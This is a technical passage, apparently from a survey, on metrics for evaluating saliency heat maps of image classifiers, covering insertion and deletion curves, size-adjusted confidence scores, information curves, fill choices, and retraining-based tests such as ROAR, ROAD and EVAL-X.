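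The deletion curve starts from the original image and sets pixels to zero in the same order. It measures how soon the classifier fails as pixels are removed, so a good heat map makes the probability fall quickly and gives a smaller area under the curve. This resembles the random-colour test of Samek and colleagues, except that it removes every pixel and always uses the same replacement value. Insertion instead measures how soon the restored pixels are enough for the classifier.

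*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes the insertion score as an average of the class score over the restored sets of pixels, whose sizes are fixed in advance. Every size therefore has equal weight, including sizes at which most of the picture is already visible. If regions A and B come from the same heat map, the probabilities for the husky photograph are 0.10, 0.30, 0.70 and 0.90 at 0%, 5%, 25% and 100% of the pixels. Joining these points with straight lines gives an area of 0.01 + 0.10 + 0.60 = 0.71, of which 0.60 comes from the stretch between 25% and 100%. A heat map that reached 0.30 with 1% of the pixels instead of 5% would raise the total only to 0.72.

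Petsiuk and colleagues introduced the curves together with a saliency method, also called RISE, which covers the picture with thousands of random masks and averages them, giving more weight to masks that leave the class probability high. They compared it with three others on ImageNet, using ResNet-50:

| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.727 | 0.108 |
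| LIME | 0.694 | 0.122 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.677 | 0.123 |
| Sliding grey window | 0.662 | 0.142 |

The order of the methods is the same on both measures and with both networks. Insertion scores were better with ResNet-50, but on deletion all four methods scored slightly better with VGG-16. This is probably because a more confident classifier has higher curves in both tests, which improves the insertion score but worsens the deletion score. Petsiuk and colleagues remark that the values are better for ResNet-50 because it is the better classifier, but this is true only of insertion. *IDGI* (Yang, Wang and Bilgic, 2023), which introduces a way of removing noise from gradient-based heat maps, also reports a version of the insertion score that divides each probability by the probability for the original image. This removes part of the difference between networks.

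The insertion and deletion curves depend only on how a heat map ranks the pixels. In *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods*, Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022) show this by changing one map from a broad glow to a small bright spot without changing the order of its values. Its insertion and deletion scores stay the same. They propose a measure called Sparsity, which is the map's highest value divided by its mean after all values are rescaled to between 0 and 1. A map with a mean of 0.1 has a Sparsity of 10. On pictures of birds, Grad-CAM's maps averaged 5.28 and those of a related method, Ablation-CAM, averaged 8.54. Sparsity doesn't involve the classifier, so a map with one bright dot in an irrelevant corner would score very well. Gomez and colleagues intend it only as a supplement to other metrics. The Compact Activation Score in *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability*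 (2025) is closer to CCG, because it rewards a map for covering a compact area that strongly influences the prediction.

Insertion may even favour larger regions. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) observes that a more spread-out map adds more secondary evidence as the picture fills in, which raises the insertion score, while deletion favours maps that pick out the important regions sharply. Vasu, Raffa and Tadepalli (2026), in *Disentangling Where and When*, make a similar argument about masks that mark nearly every pixel as simply important or unimportant. If two such masks both contain the evidence and cover shares a₁ < a₂ of the picture, they prove that the larger mask's insertion score is higher by at least

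½ × σ × (a₂ − a₁)²,

where σ is the smallest slope of the larger mask's insertion curve between a₁ and a₂. Once all the pixels in the smaller mask are back, it gives no guidance about which pixels to restore next, while the larger mask still does.

Vasu and colleagues' results for kitchen videos fit this pattern. Their method kept 12.4% of the pixels and scored 0.75 on insertion, against 0.81 for a simpler version that kept 20.2%. On deletion the smaller mask was clearly better, with 0.27 against 0.43. But the formula guarantees only a small part of the insertion gap. With these two areas, even a steep slope of 5 gives a minimum advantage of about 0.015, and the observed gap was 0.06. The larger mask may have ordered its pixels better. Vasu and colleagues treat deletion as their primary measure, and their method does best on it, so both measures are worth looking at.

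One remedy is to report a few points on the curve along with the area under it. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026), which presents a method for finding sufficient pixels, reports the insertion score and also gives results for keeping only the top 10% and top 20%. These points show how the classifier performs on small regions, which the area under the whole curve largely hides.

### Measuring size by information instead of area

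All of these metrics count every pixel equally, whether it shows blank sky or an animal's eye. Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2019) object to this in *XRAI* for two reasons. First, a few pixels along an edge can convey more than many pixels from a smooth area. A sketch of a cat, for example, is easier to recognise than a patch of its fur with the same number of pixels. Second, counting pixels penalises methods that mark connected regions, because a grainy map can spread the same number of pixels over much more of the picture.

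They measure the information in a hybrid image by its file size instead. They compress the hybrid and the original in the lossless WebP image format, then divide the hybrid's file size by the original's. If the original takes 60 kilobytes and the hybrid takes 12, the hybrid has an information level of 0.20. Smooth areas compress well, so restoring a patch of clear sky adds almost nothing to the file, while restoring an equal area of fur adds a lot. File size stands in for the image's entropy, the theoretical minimum amount of data needed to describe it, which nobody can calculate exactly for a photograph.

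Yang and colleagues describe the procedure in detail. They blur each picture with a radius of 20 pixels and make 25 hybrid images, restoring between 0% and 100% of the pixels. They compute the information level of every hybrid and sort the hybrids from all the pictures into 100 bins by level. Two curves follow:

- The accuracy information curve plots the proportion of hybrids in each bin that the classifier gets right.
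- The softmax information curve plots the median, in each bin, of the hybrid's class probability divided by the original's.

The area under each curve is the score, and higher is better. Unlike SCG, the softmax curve doesn't subtract the base image's probability. The accuracy curve measures accuracy, which insertion and SCG don't.

Kapishnikov and colleagues tested nine ways of ranking pixels on ImageNet. Several use integrated gradients, which adds up the gradients as the picture changes gradually from a plain baseline, such as a black image, to the original. Their own method, XRAI, divides the picture into segments and ranks them by their integrated gradients per unit of area. "Gradient × input" multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. Two of the rankings, edge detection and random order, do not use the classifier.

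| Method | ResNet-50, softmax | ResNet-50, accuracy | Inception, softmax | Inception, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.749 | 0.728 | 0.720 | 0.727 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.760 | 0.727 | 0.703 | 0.724 |
| Integrated gradients, four random baselines | 0.623 | 0.636 | 0.595 | 0.638 |
| Integrated gradients, black and white baselines | 0.575 | 0.579 | 0.601 | 0.634 |
| Edge detector | 0.473 | 0.552 | 0.403 | 0.514 |
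| Gradient | 0.521 | 0.532 | 0.480 | 0.543 |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | 0.515 | 0.527 | 0.530 | 0.576 |
| Random | 0.445 | 0.473 | 0.278 | 0.401 |
| Gradient × input | 0.315 | 0.392 | 0.298 | 0.409 |

XRAI and Grad-CAM score far higher than the other methods and close to each other. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM has a higher softmax score than XRAI and their accuracy scores differ by only 0.001, although Kapishnikov and colleagues say that XRAI outperforms all the other methods.

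On the ResNet-50 accuracy curve, the edge detector scored higher than plain gradients (0.552 to 0.532) and integrated gradients with a black baseline. It scored lower than both on the other three curves. Kapishnikov and colleagues explain that edge detection typically does well only when one object fills most of the picture, because most of the edges then belong to that object. Random order scored higher than gradient × input on both ResNet-50 curves and slightly lower on both Inception curves. By this measure, a saliency method that does no better than random order gives no useful information about which pixels to restore.

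Part of the gap between the methods may come from the file size. Isolated sharp pixels on a blurred background create many small edges that weren't in the original, and these compress badly. With a grainy map, the edges add to the file size along with the pixels themselves, so the picture reaches a high information level while most of it is still blurred. This would hurt random order and the gradient methods and help XRAI and Grad-CAM, which mark connected areas. Kapishnikov and colleagues want coherent regions to do well partly because cluttered pictures are harder for people to take in. That preference is reasonable, but it concerns human viewers, and the information curves mix it into a test of what the classifier needs.

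The values also depend heavily on how the researchers set up the test, so scores from different papers can't be compared. Yang and colleagues measured integrated gradients with a black baseline on the same type of ResNet-50 and got an accuracy score of 0.162, compared with 0.527 in the 2019 table. Plain gradients got 0.108, compared with 0.532 in 2019, so the ranking of the two methods also reversed. Yang and colleagues used the earlier team's code to compute the information level, so the difference probably comes from other choices, such as the blur, the percentages or the bins.

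Yang and colleagues found that grouping the hybrids by file size spreads them unevenly across the bins. The bins for low information levels contain few pictures, so the curve is erratic in the range where a concise region should show its advantage. They replaced file size with MS-SSIM, a measure of how similar two pictures look, which fills the bins more evenly and gives smoother curves. But MS-SSIM is designed to ignore details that people wouldn't notice, and a classifier may well use some of them.

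### How much credit a smaller region gets

The table below compares the metrics at fixed probabilities, changing only the size of the region. The classifier gives the original a probability of 0.90, the base image 0.10 and the region 0.70, and it is right every time. The values are calculated assuming that the crop has the same area and probability as the region, and that the insertion curve rises in a straight line from the base image to the region and in another from the region to the original.

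| Region's share of the picture | CCG | Crop score | Insertion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 | −0.34 | 0.60 |
| 25% | 3.0 | −1.03 | 0.70 |
| 10% | 7.5 | −1.95 | 0.76 |
| 5% | 15 | −2.64 | 0.78 |
| 2.5% | 30 | −2.64 | 0.79 |

Halving the region doubles CCG, whether the region shrinks from 50% to 25% of the image or from 5% to 2.5%. It also lowers the crop score by 0.69 until the crop reaches 5%, after which shrinking it further does not improve the score. The change in the insertion score depends on how much area is removed. Going from 50% to 25% adds 0.10, but going from 5% to 2.5% adds only 0.01.

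CCG is the natural choice for finding the smallest region that still gives the right answer, as with the robot that has to recognise a floor from a few details. But its steep reward for small regions makes the mean unstable. If nine pictures score 2 and one scores 20, the mean is 3.8, so it is wise to report the median as well. The same reward can also put scraps that no person would recognise at the top of the ranking.

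The crop score works best for pictures with a single compact object. It needs only one run of the classifier per region and no replacement pixels. But it is a poor test of methods that produce scattered maps, because for these it mostly measures how far apart the highlighted pixels are.

Insertion and deletion curves are better for comparing whole heat maps, since they don't require a starting percentage and use the complete ranking, but they take more computing. Yang and colleagues restored 5% of the pixels at a time, or about 20 runs per heat map, and *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* changed 1.8% at a time, or about 56 runs. CCG can need up to 51, though it usually stops much sooner. Information curves make sense when some of the methods mark smooth areas and others mark fine detail, provided the analyst runs all of them with the same settings and includes edges and random order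 for comparison.

Researchers can also give every method the same area to select, so the score needs no penalty for size. *R³Sieve* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for models that answer questions about high-resolution pictures. Each method selects crops with the same total area, and the score is how often the model then answers correctly. The model also sees the full picture, so the test shows how much the crops help but not whether they would be enough alone.

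## What the two scores found on scene-recognition networks

Selvaraj and colleagues tried SCG and CCG on photographs of places because they expected human ratings to be less consistent for scenes than for objects. They compared occlusion, gradients and C-MWP on two networks based on AlexNet, a 2012 design, so their numbers may not carry over to newer networks. Dabkowski and Gal got slightly larger regions for AlexNet than for two stronger networks, possibly because AlexNet needs more evidence to recognise something.

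### Six floors and 365 kinds of scene

The smaller dataset, Building-Floor, comes from the robot that had to recognise six floors from outside the lift. Selvaraj and colleagues took ten pictures of each floor at the same time of day, from almost the same spot, and used three for training and seven for testing. Some pictures of one floor show only a brown wall, and an off-the-shelf object detector could not tell them from pictures of another nearly empty floor. The robot's own network classified every test picture correctly. Its first seven layers came from a network already trained on scenes, and its training also compared pairs of pictures, which pushes the network's representations of different floors further apart. The researchers think it did well partly because the test pictures closely resemble the training pictures. *Classifier Labels as Language Grounding for Explanations* (Selvaraj,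 Veloso and Rosenthal, 2018) describes the same robot and its surroundings in more detail.

The other dataset is Places365, a public collection of indoor and outdoor photographs in 365 categories. Selvaraj and colleagues picked 200 of the photographs at random and used an AlexNet that its developers had trained on about 1.8 million pictures.

They ran occlusion with grey squares 10, 50 and 100 pixels wide. In a picture 227 pixels wide, the smallest square covers 0.2% of the area and the largest covers 19%. They used the gradient heat maps raw and after two or five dilations, which spread each high value to the neighbouring pixels. These dilations come before region selection and are separate from the one that enlarges a region for CCG. They ran C-MWP with only one setting, taking its maps from an early layer, pool2, because later layers locate features less precisely. Zhang and colleagues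 had chosen a later layer, conv5, for their own AlexNet-type network after trying several layers on separate pictures.

### C-MWP usually came first

The table gives the average SCG followed by the average CCG. It leaves out raw gradients and the two larger occlusion squares, which usually did worse.

| Method | Starting region | Floors, blur | Floors, black | Places365, blur | Places365, black |
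|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-MWP | 25% | 0.71 / 1.20 | 0.39 / 1.13 | 0.50 / 1.37 | 0.37 / 1.15 |
| Gradients, 2 dilations | 25% | 0.61 / 1.07 | 0.31 / 0.74 | 0.43 / 1.12 | 0.20 / 0.88 |
| Gradients, 5 dilations | 25% | 0.57 / 1.16 | 0.30 / 0.88 | 0.44 / 1.16 | 0.25 / 0.90 |
| Occlusion, 10 pixels | 25% | 0.43 / 1.14 | 0.34 / 0.98 | 0.31 / 0.93 | 0.23 / 0.77 |
| C-MWP | 5% | 0.40 / 2.08 | 0.22 / 1.62 | 0.27 / 1.62 | 0.21 / 1.25 |
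| Gradients, 2 dilations | 5% | 0.35 / 2.37 | 0.28 / 0.98 | 0.29 / 1.28 | 0.15 / 0.94 |
| Gradients, 5 dilations | 5% | 0.31 / 1.89 | 0.22 / 1.22 | 0.28 / 1.30 | 0.18 / 0.96 |
| Occlusion, 10 pixels | 5% | 0.25 / 1.61 | 0.22 / 1.32 | 0.20 / 1.03 | 0.16 / 0.88 |

C-MWP came first in 13 of the 16 comparisons, which covered two scores, two datasets, two base images (blur and black) and two region sizes. Gradients with two dilations won the other three, all at the 5% region size. They had a higher CCG on the floors with blur (2.37 against 2.08), a higher SCG on the floors with black (0.28 against 0.22) and a slightly higher SCG on Places365 with blur (0.29 against 0.27). C-MWP's lead is more impressive because gradients had three settings, and so more chances to win, while C-MWP had one. But the comparisons reuse the same pictures and heat maps, so they are far from independent.

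Of the 56 CCG averages for single methods, 25 are below 1, the score of the whole picture. On Places365 with a black base image, every setting of gradients and occlusion averages below 1. C-MWP is the only method whose averages are all above 1.

The relationship between the two scores is also odd. A region that covers 25% of the picture and produces the right answer immediately doesn't grow, so its CCG is exactly four times its SCG. If no region had needed to grow, C-MWP's SCG of 0.71 on the floors with blur would have given a CCG of 2.84, but the reported CCG is 1.20. Assuming that both averages cover the same pictures, regions that didn't grow can account for at most 0.30 of the 0.71. The rest must come from hybrid images that restored a lot of confidence but were still misclassified. That is surprising for a network choosing among only six floors, and Selvaraj and colleagues don't report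 how many regions grew.

Growth therefore seems to have strongly affected CCG. Raw gradients on the floors with black had a CCG of 0.70 whether they started from 5% or 25%. Raw gradients select scattered dots, so growth may have expanded both starting regions to cover most of the picture.

The low scores for occlusion may have a simpler cause. The paper gives the heat map as

H = 1 − (1/J) × Σ pⱼVⱼ,

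where J is the number of positions of the grey square, pⱼ is the class probability with the square at position j, and Vⱼ is 1 for visible pixels and 0 for covered ones. Suppose a picture has only two parts, a door and a wall. Covering the door lowers the probability to 0.1, and covering the wall leaves it at 0.9. The door is visible only when the square covers the wall, so its value is 1 − 0.9/2 = 0.55. The wall's value is 1 − 0.1/2 = 0.95. The formula thus ranks the wall above the door, which is the wrong way round.

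The formula may only be misprinted, since according to the text important pixels should get high values, and the same page has the citations for occlusion and gradients swapped. But if the software used the formula as printed, the experiment tested the pixels that occlusion ranks as least important. Scores for randomly chosen pixels would have helped settle this, because a map that ranks pixels in reverse order should do worse than chance.

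### Blur and black give different rankings

Selvaraj and colleagues rank gradients above occlusion. With the settings they use for their side-by-side pictures, five dilations and a 10-pixel square, gradients score higher in every comparison on Places365, though switching the base image from blur to black shrinks their lead in SCG at 25% from 0.13 to 0.02. On the floors, the ranking depends on the base image. For SCG at 25%, gradients lead 0.57 to 0.43 with blur, but occlusion leads 0.34 to 0.30 with black. CCG reverses in the same way at both region sizes. For SCG at 5%, gradients lead with blur and the two methods tie with black.

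These results are hard to reconcile with the paper's remark that changing the "kernel parameter" did not significantly affect the scores or the ranking. The paper uses "kernel" to mean the operation that produces the base image. The remark comes from initial experiments and may refer only to the width of the blur. It would be wrong if it also covered the choice between blur and black, which can also lower C-MWP's SCG on the floors from 0.71 to 0.39.

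Later research found similar reversals. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* (Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström, 2024) compared three methods on handwritten digits by replacing the most important pixels first. With random noise as the fill, gradients scored best (20.23, where lower is better) and layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the class score back through the network, scored worst (25.19). With blur, relevance propagation scored best (19.31), ahead of gradients (22.96). *Back to the Baseline* (2025) concludes that rankings by insertion and deletion depend heavily on the fill. Researchers therefore can't assume that a new experiment will show the stability that Selvaraj and colleagues describe.

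### Pixels that two methods both select

The three methods often select quite different pixels, so Selvaraj and colleagues tested whether the pixels that two methods both select are especially informative. They took the top 25% or 5% of pixels from each method, kept only the overlap and scored it in the usual way.

The overlap of two methods' highlighted regions had a higher CCG than either method alone in 22 of 24 comparisons, and usually a lower SCG. The highest CCG in the study, 3.30, came from the overlap of C-MWP and gradients at 5% on the floors with blur, where the two methods alone scored 2.08 and 1.89. This overlap had an SCG of 0.16, compared with 0.40 for C-MWP and 0.31 for gradients. In one picture, the overlap covered a glass door, which only one of the six floors has, and the hallway behind it. The overlap of all three methods had, on average, an even higher CCG and an even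 lower SCG.

CCG divides by the area, so the overlap's smaller size could raise its score even if agreement between methods is uninformative. Single methods also score higher for this reason when they start from 5% instead of 25%.

A fairer test would compare the overlap with a single method's region of the same size. The paper doesn't give the size of the overlaps, but two unrelated regions that each cover 25% of a picture would overlap on about 6% of it. C-MWP's top 5% is therefore a better comparison than its top 25%, although the real overlaps may be larger than chance would produce. The table shows CCG.

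| Starting region | Floors, blur | Floors, black | Places365, blur | Places365, black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-MWP, top 25% | 1.20 | 1.13 | 1.37 | 1.15 |
| C-MWP, top 5% | 2.08 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 1.25 |
| Overlap of C-MWP and gradients, top 25% of each | 2.39 | 1.69 | 1.55 | 1.22 |
| Overlap of C-MWP and gradients, top 5% of each | 3.30 | 2.30 | 1.86 | 1.37 |

On Places365, C-MWP's top 5% scores slightly higher than the overlap of the two 25% regions. On the floors, the overlap still scores higher, but its lead over C-MWP shrinks from 1.19 to 0.31 with blur and from 0.56 to 0.07 with black. Most of the apparent benefit of agreement at 25% could therefore come from the overlap's smaller area.

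The overlaps at 5% have no such comparison, because the study didn't test any method on its own with a region smaller than 5%. Two unrelated 5% regions would share only about 130 pixels. To find out whether agreement helps, an analyst could measure the overlap in each picture and cut C-MWP's map to the same size.

One result favours agreement even without dividing by area. On the floors with a black base image at 5%, C-MWP, gradients and their overlap all have an SCG of 0.22, so the overlap restores as much confidence as either complete region with fewer pixels. But with a blurred base image the overlap restores much less than either, so the first result could be specific to the black base image.

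The region where two methods agree can also score lower than the region from a single good method. On Places365, the overlap of gradients and occlusion had a lower CCG than C-MWP alone for both region sizes and both base images.

### Few pictures and no controls

The averages cover 38 floor pictures and 180 from Places365, and Selvaraj and colleagues give no confidence intervals. If the SCG of individual pictures had a standard deviation of 0.3 (an invented but plausible figure), the 95% interval around an average would be about ±0.10 for the floors and ±0.04 for Places365. Comparing methods on the same pictures can give narrower intervals for the differences, but calculating how much narrower would require the individual scores. The floor results are less certain than the number of pictures suggests, because the 38 pictures are repeated views of only six scenes. The 180 Places365 pictures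 cover fewer than half of the 365 categories.

The study also has no control regions, such as random pixels or a central patch. C-MWP's SCG of 0.71 shows that its regions contain a lot of what the network needs, but a central patch might have scored nearly as well. A fixed patch could do particularly well on the floors, because the robot always stops in almost the same place, so a glass door would appear in almost the same part of the picture. In Dabkowski and Gal's tests, a central box located the main object with an error rate of 46.3%, lower than those of two published saliency methods (48.1% and 57.8%).

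Random pixels can also be a hard control to beat. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* found that many popular methods estimated importance no better than a random ranking. This control matters most for the results that used a black fill. On breast scans, *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* found that saliency methods performed about as well as random masking when the fill had a fixed intensity, probably because such fills make the images too different from the network's training images.

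A random scatter of pixels has a different shape from most highlighted regions, so it isn't a perfect control. The same-shaped patches in *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* suggest a better one. For SCG, an analyst could move the outline of the highlighted region to several other places in the picture and subtract the average score at those places from the region's own score. This would show whether the region's position matters when size and shape are held constant.

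*MambaLIFT* (Kakati and Puhan, 2026) shows what controls and intervals can add. It tested saliency methods on VMamba, a newer kind of image network, using 1,000 pictures to choose the settings and another 1,000 to compare the methods. Its score is the area under the deletion curve when the least important pixels are removed first, minus the area when the most important are removed first, so an uninformative map should score about 0. On the larger of two networks, random maps scored 0.01. Gradient × input scored −0.06, with a 95% interval from −0.17 to 0.05, so there was no evidence that it did better than an uninformative map. The paper's own method beat its closest rival when deleted pixels were filled with the average colour, with an interval for the difference from 0.03 to 0.16. When they were filled by blurring, the interval ran from −0.03 to 0.09, so neither method was clearly better.

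### Leaving out the failures

The 2018 averages omit about a tenth of the test pictures, 4 of the 42 floor pictures and 20 of the 200 from Places365. It is reasonable to drop pictures whose base image had a higher class probability than the original, because that comparison depends only on the picture and the fill. But Selvaraj and colleagues also list pictures whose hybrid had a lower probability than the base image. The region itself may have misled the classifier on those pictures, and dropping them removes negative scores that count against the saliency method. For example, if nine pictures score 0.40 and a tenth scores −0.20, dropping the tenth raises the average from 0.34 to 0.40.

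Leaving out pictures that needed more than 50 growth steps can even change which method ranks first on CCG. Suppose one method succeeds on all 100 test pictures with an average CCG of 1.5, while another fails on ten and averages 1.6 on the other 90. The second method ranks first if the failures are left out, but if each failure counts as 0, its average drops to 1.44 and it ranks second. The paper gives only one count of pictures per dataset, so the researchers may have dropped a picture for every method if any method failed on it. All methods would then be compared on the same pictures, but readers still couldn't tell which method had failed.

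The 50-step limit probably favours compact regions. A square that covers 5% of the picture grows to about 44% in 50 steps if it stays clear of the edges. If it began in the wrong place, the network may still give the wrong answer, and the picture is then left out of the average. Scattered dots fill the whole picture long before step 50. The hybrid is then identical to the original, so the network gives the same answer for both, usually with a CCG of about 1, and this poor result stays in the average.

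Even so, the dropped failures are too few to explain C-MWP's lead on Places365. The limit removed roughly 5% of pictures at the smaller region size. If C-MWP had failed on all of them, counting them as 0 would lower its CCG with blur from 1.62 to about 1.54, still well above the best gradient result of 1.30.

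## Choosing what replaces the hidden pixels

All these tests except the crop score replace the pixels they hide with a fill, and the classifier reacts to this fill as well as to the region. In the 2018 study, switching the fill from blur to black reversed the ranking of gradients and occlusion on the floor pictures. No colour or pattern is neutral, because an ordinary convolutional network cannot represent a missing pixel and computes its class scores from whatever values it receives.

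### Three faults a fill can have

A fill can leave behind evidence that the classifier can use. Blur removes fine detail but keeps broad shapes and colours, so Dabkowski and Gal warn that it works poorly on pictures with little fine detail to lose, such as seashores and mountains. If the classifier is almost as confident on the blurred copy as on the original, SCG has a small denominator and becomes unreliable.

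A fill can also add evidence. Dabkowski and Gal note that a plain green patch may suggest grass and so raise the probability of classes that often appear with grass, such as "giraffe". Black can suggest "night". The boundary between the region and the fill can add evidence too, because a jagged mask adds fine edges to the picture. In the worst case the mask forms an adversarial pattern, like the almost invisible one that stopped a classifier from recognising a tabby cat. A saliency method that adjusts its mask to get a certain response from the classifier can produce such a pattern by accident. Dabkowski and Gal therefore penalise differences between neighbouring mask values, and suggest creating the mask at low resolution and enlarging it, which also smooths it.

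Finally, a fill can make the picture so unlike the classifier's training data that its predictions become unreliable. Gomez and colleagues plotted a ResNet-50's internal representations of 100 bird pictures at various stages of masking, along with those of 500 unaltered ones. Once black covered 40% of a picture, its representation was already far from those of the unaltered pictures. The representations of blurred pictures also moved away, but apparently less far, probably because blurring keeps the broad structure of the original. That same structure also leaves evidence that the classifier can use.

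In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet pictures with the average colour, and the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. But new networks trained on pictures altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore still held most of the information, and the original network failed mainly because it had not been trained on such pictures.

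### Blur, random colours and crops

Blur takes one filter and no extra training, and it avoids hard edges between colours. Its main weakness is that it leaves evidence of the hidden pixels that the classifier can still use. *What Pixels Are Enough?* shows how much this can matter. Its method, SEAMS, searches for a small mask that preserves the class probability when a mixture of blurred and distorted copies of the picture fills the rest. The masks in this comparison kept less than 2% of the picture on average. The table shows the class probability when plain grey or plain blur fills the rest.

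| Picture | Grey fill | Blur fill |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of ten pictures | 0.682 | 0.934 |
| Spaniel | 0.341 | 0.932 |
| Coucal (a bird) | 0.261 | 1.000 |
| Carousel | 0.967 | 0.968 |

Choosing blur or grey makes no difference for the carousel, but the same pixels of the coucal look completely sufficient with blur and clearly insufficient with grey. SEAMS found its masks using blur, which gives blur an advantage, and the paper attributes the gap to the masks' reliance on the coarse context that blur preserves. Grey may also have misled the network. The comparison doesn't show how much the mask itself contributed, because it lacks the probability for the blurred picture with no pixels restored, which SCG would subtract.

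Random colours with added noise remove more of the original evidence. When Dabkowski and Gal trained their masking network, they used a strong blur half the time and a random colour with noise the other half, with a new draw every time. They report that this greatly improved the masks because the network could no longer adapt to a single fill. When random colours are used in a test, averaging over draws takes many classifier runs and the pictures still look unnatural, as in the procedure of Samek and colleagues.

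Cropping needs no fill, but like the crop score, it suits only compact regions. Gomez and colleagues list random crops among the standard changes researchers make to training images, so many classifiers have learned from partial views.

### Retraining the classifier on altered pictures

Hooker and colleagues deal with unfamiliar pictures by making them familiar. Their method, RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), has four steps:

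1. Compute a heat map for every training and test picture.
2. Replace the most important pixels in each picture with the average colour, at levels of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training pictures for each level.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test pictures. The more the accuracy falls, the better the saliency method.

One test of the idea used artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the class. The features were removed in the worst possible order, with the useless ones first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as it would if the informative features had been removed first. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until 75% of the features were gone and only the informative ones remained.

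On photographs, only two kinds of method clearly beat a random order, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. Both combine 15 heat maps made from noisy copies of the same picture. The experiment took a great deal of compute. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for each combination of 18 methods, five levels and three datasets, which comes to 1,350 training runs.

A more basic objection is that ROAR tests a different network from the one the heat maps explain. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If accuracy doesn't fall, the pixels may have been useless, or other pixels may carry the same information. If a classifier recognises polar bears only by the snow, as in the earlier example, a faithful heat map marks the snow. But a new network trained without the snow can learn to recognise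 the bear instead, so accuracy barely changes and the faithful map gets a poor score.

In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) show that a map can also score well for reasons unrelated to the classifier. They compared two ways of removing pixels at random from pictures of birds. Retrained networks still reached 71% accuracy when they removed half of the pixels individually, but only 28% when they removed a single rectangle of the same area. Neither method used information about the original classifier, but the rectangle got a much better ROAR score because it hid whole parts of the bird.

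Blurring a heat map also makes its region more compact. It can't add information about the classifier, since it uses only the map, yet it improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. Song and colleagues conclude that a map with a better ROAR score doesn't necessarily contain more information about the classifier.

### When the shape of the mask gives away the class

Retraining creates another problem, because the new network can learn from the shape of the gap. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that detects whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good heat map marks the object, so ROAR removes pixels on the left in one class and on the right in the other. The new network can tell the classes apart by the position of the gap alone, so its accuracy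 stays high and the good heat map gets a bad score.

Rong and colleagues describe the problem with mutual information, written I(a; b), which measures how much knowing one thing tells about another. If C is the class, M the mask and x′ the picture after filling, then

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′).

The left-hand side is what the filled picture reveals about the class, which largely determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The terms on the right are:

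- **I(C; x′ | M)**, what the picture reveals to someone who already knows the mask. This is what the test ought to measure.
- **I(C; M)**, what the mask reveals on its own.
- **I(C; M | x′)**, what the mask would still add for someone who has seen the filled picture.

If the fill is one recognisable colour, the picture shows the mask. Being told the mask as well then adds nothing, so the last term is zero and the mask's own information counts in full.

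The effect is large on real pictures. Rong and colleagues trained a network to classify pictures from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes, using masks alone, without any of the original pixels. The network reached almost 80% accuracy with masks from one saliency method, compared with 85% for a network that saw the full pictures. Another small network could identify almost without error which pixels a fixed colour had replaced.

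SCG and CCG are less prone to this problem because they don't retrain the classifier, so it can't learn to infer the class from the masks. It could still recognise an object from the region's outline, such as the shape of a giraffe.

Some saliency methods create such codes themselves. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) studied methods that train two networks together, one to select pixels and another to predict the class from them. One of these methods, L2X, reached 96.0% accuracy on handwritten digits while selecting a single pixel out of 784. One pixel can't show which digit it belongs to. The selecting network had recognised the digit and encoded it in the pixel's position, which requires only ten positions, one for each digit. The selected pixel therefore explains nothing about how the network recognised the digit.

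ROAR could miss this, since a retrained network can learn the same code. Jethani and colleagues instead train an evaluation network, EVAL-X, on pictures in which each pixel independently has a 50% chance of being hidden. The positions of the hidden pixels are then unrelated to the class, so there is no code to learn. The table shows how accurately each method's own network, and then EVAL-X, can predict digits from the selected pixels. INVASE is another method that trains two networks together, and REAL-X is Jethani and colleagues' method.

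| Method | Its own network | EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X's accuracy fell almost to the 10% expected from guessing. On chest X-rays, about half of which showed an enlarged heart, it fell from 75.0% to 54.0%.

EVAL-X has limits too. It is another new network, so it tests whether the selected pixels predict the class, which may differ from what the original classifier uses. It was also trained on pictures with about half of their pixels missing, so a picture with only one pixel left is unlike its training data. That hardly matters for L2X's digits, which nobody could recognise from one pixel, but in other cases EVAL-X could give no credit to a small region that does contain evidence.

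### Estimating the missing pixels

Rong and colleagues' remedy is to make the gap hard to see. Their test, Remove and Debias (ROAD), replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours. The four direct neighbours have a weight of 1/6 each and the four diagonal ones 1/12 each. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, ROAD solves the equations for all of them together. It then adds a little random noise so that a network can't detect the exact averages.

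Rong and colleagues ranked eight saliency methods twice, once by removing the most important pixels first and once by removing the least important first. When they replaced the removed pixels with a fixed colour and retrained the classifier, the correlation between the two rankings was −0.01. Of the four methods they plotted, one came last in one ranking and first in the other. When they used estimated pixel values instead, the correlation rose to 0.61.

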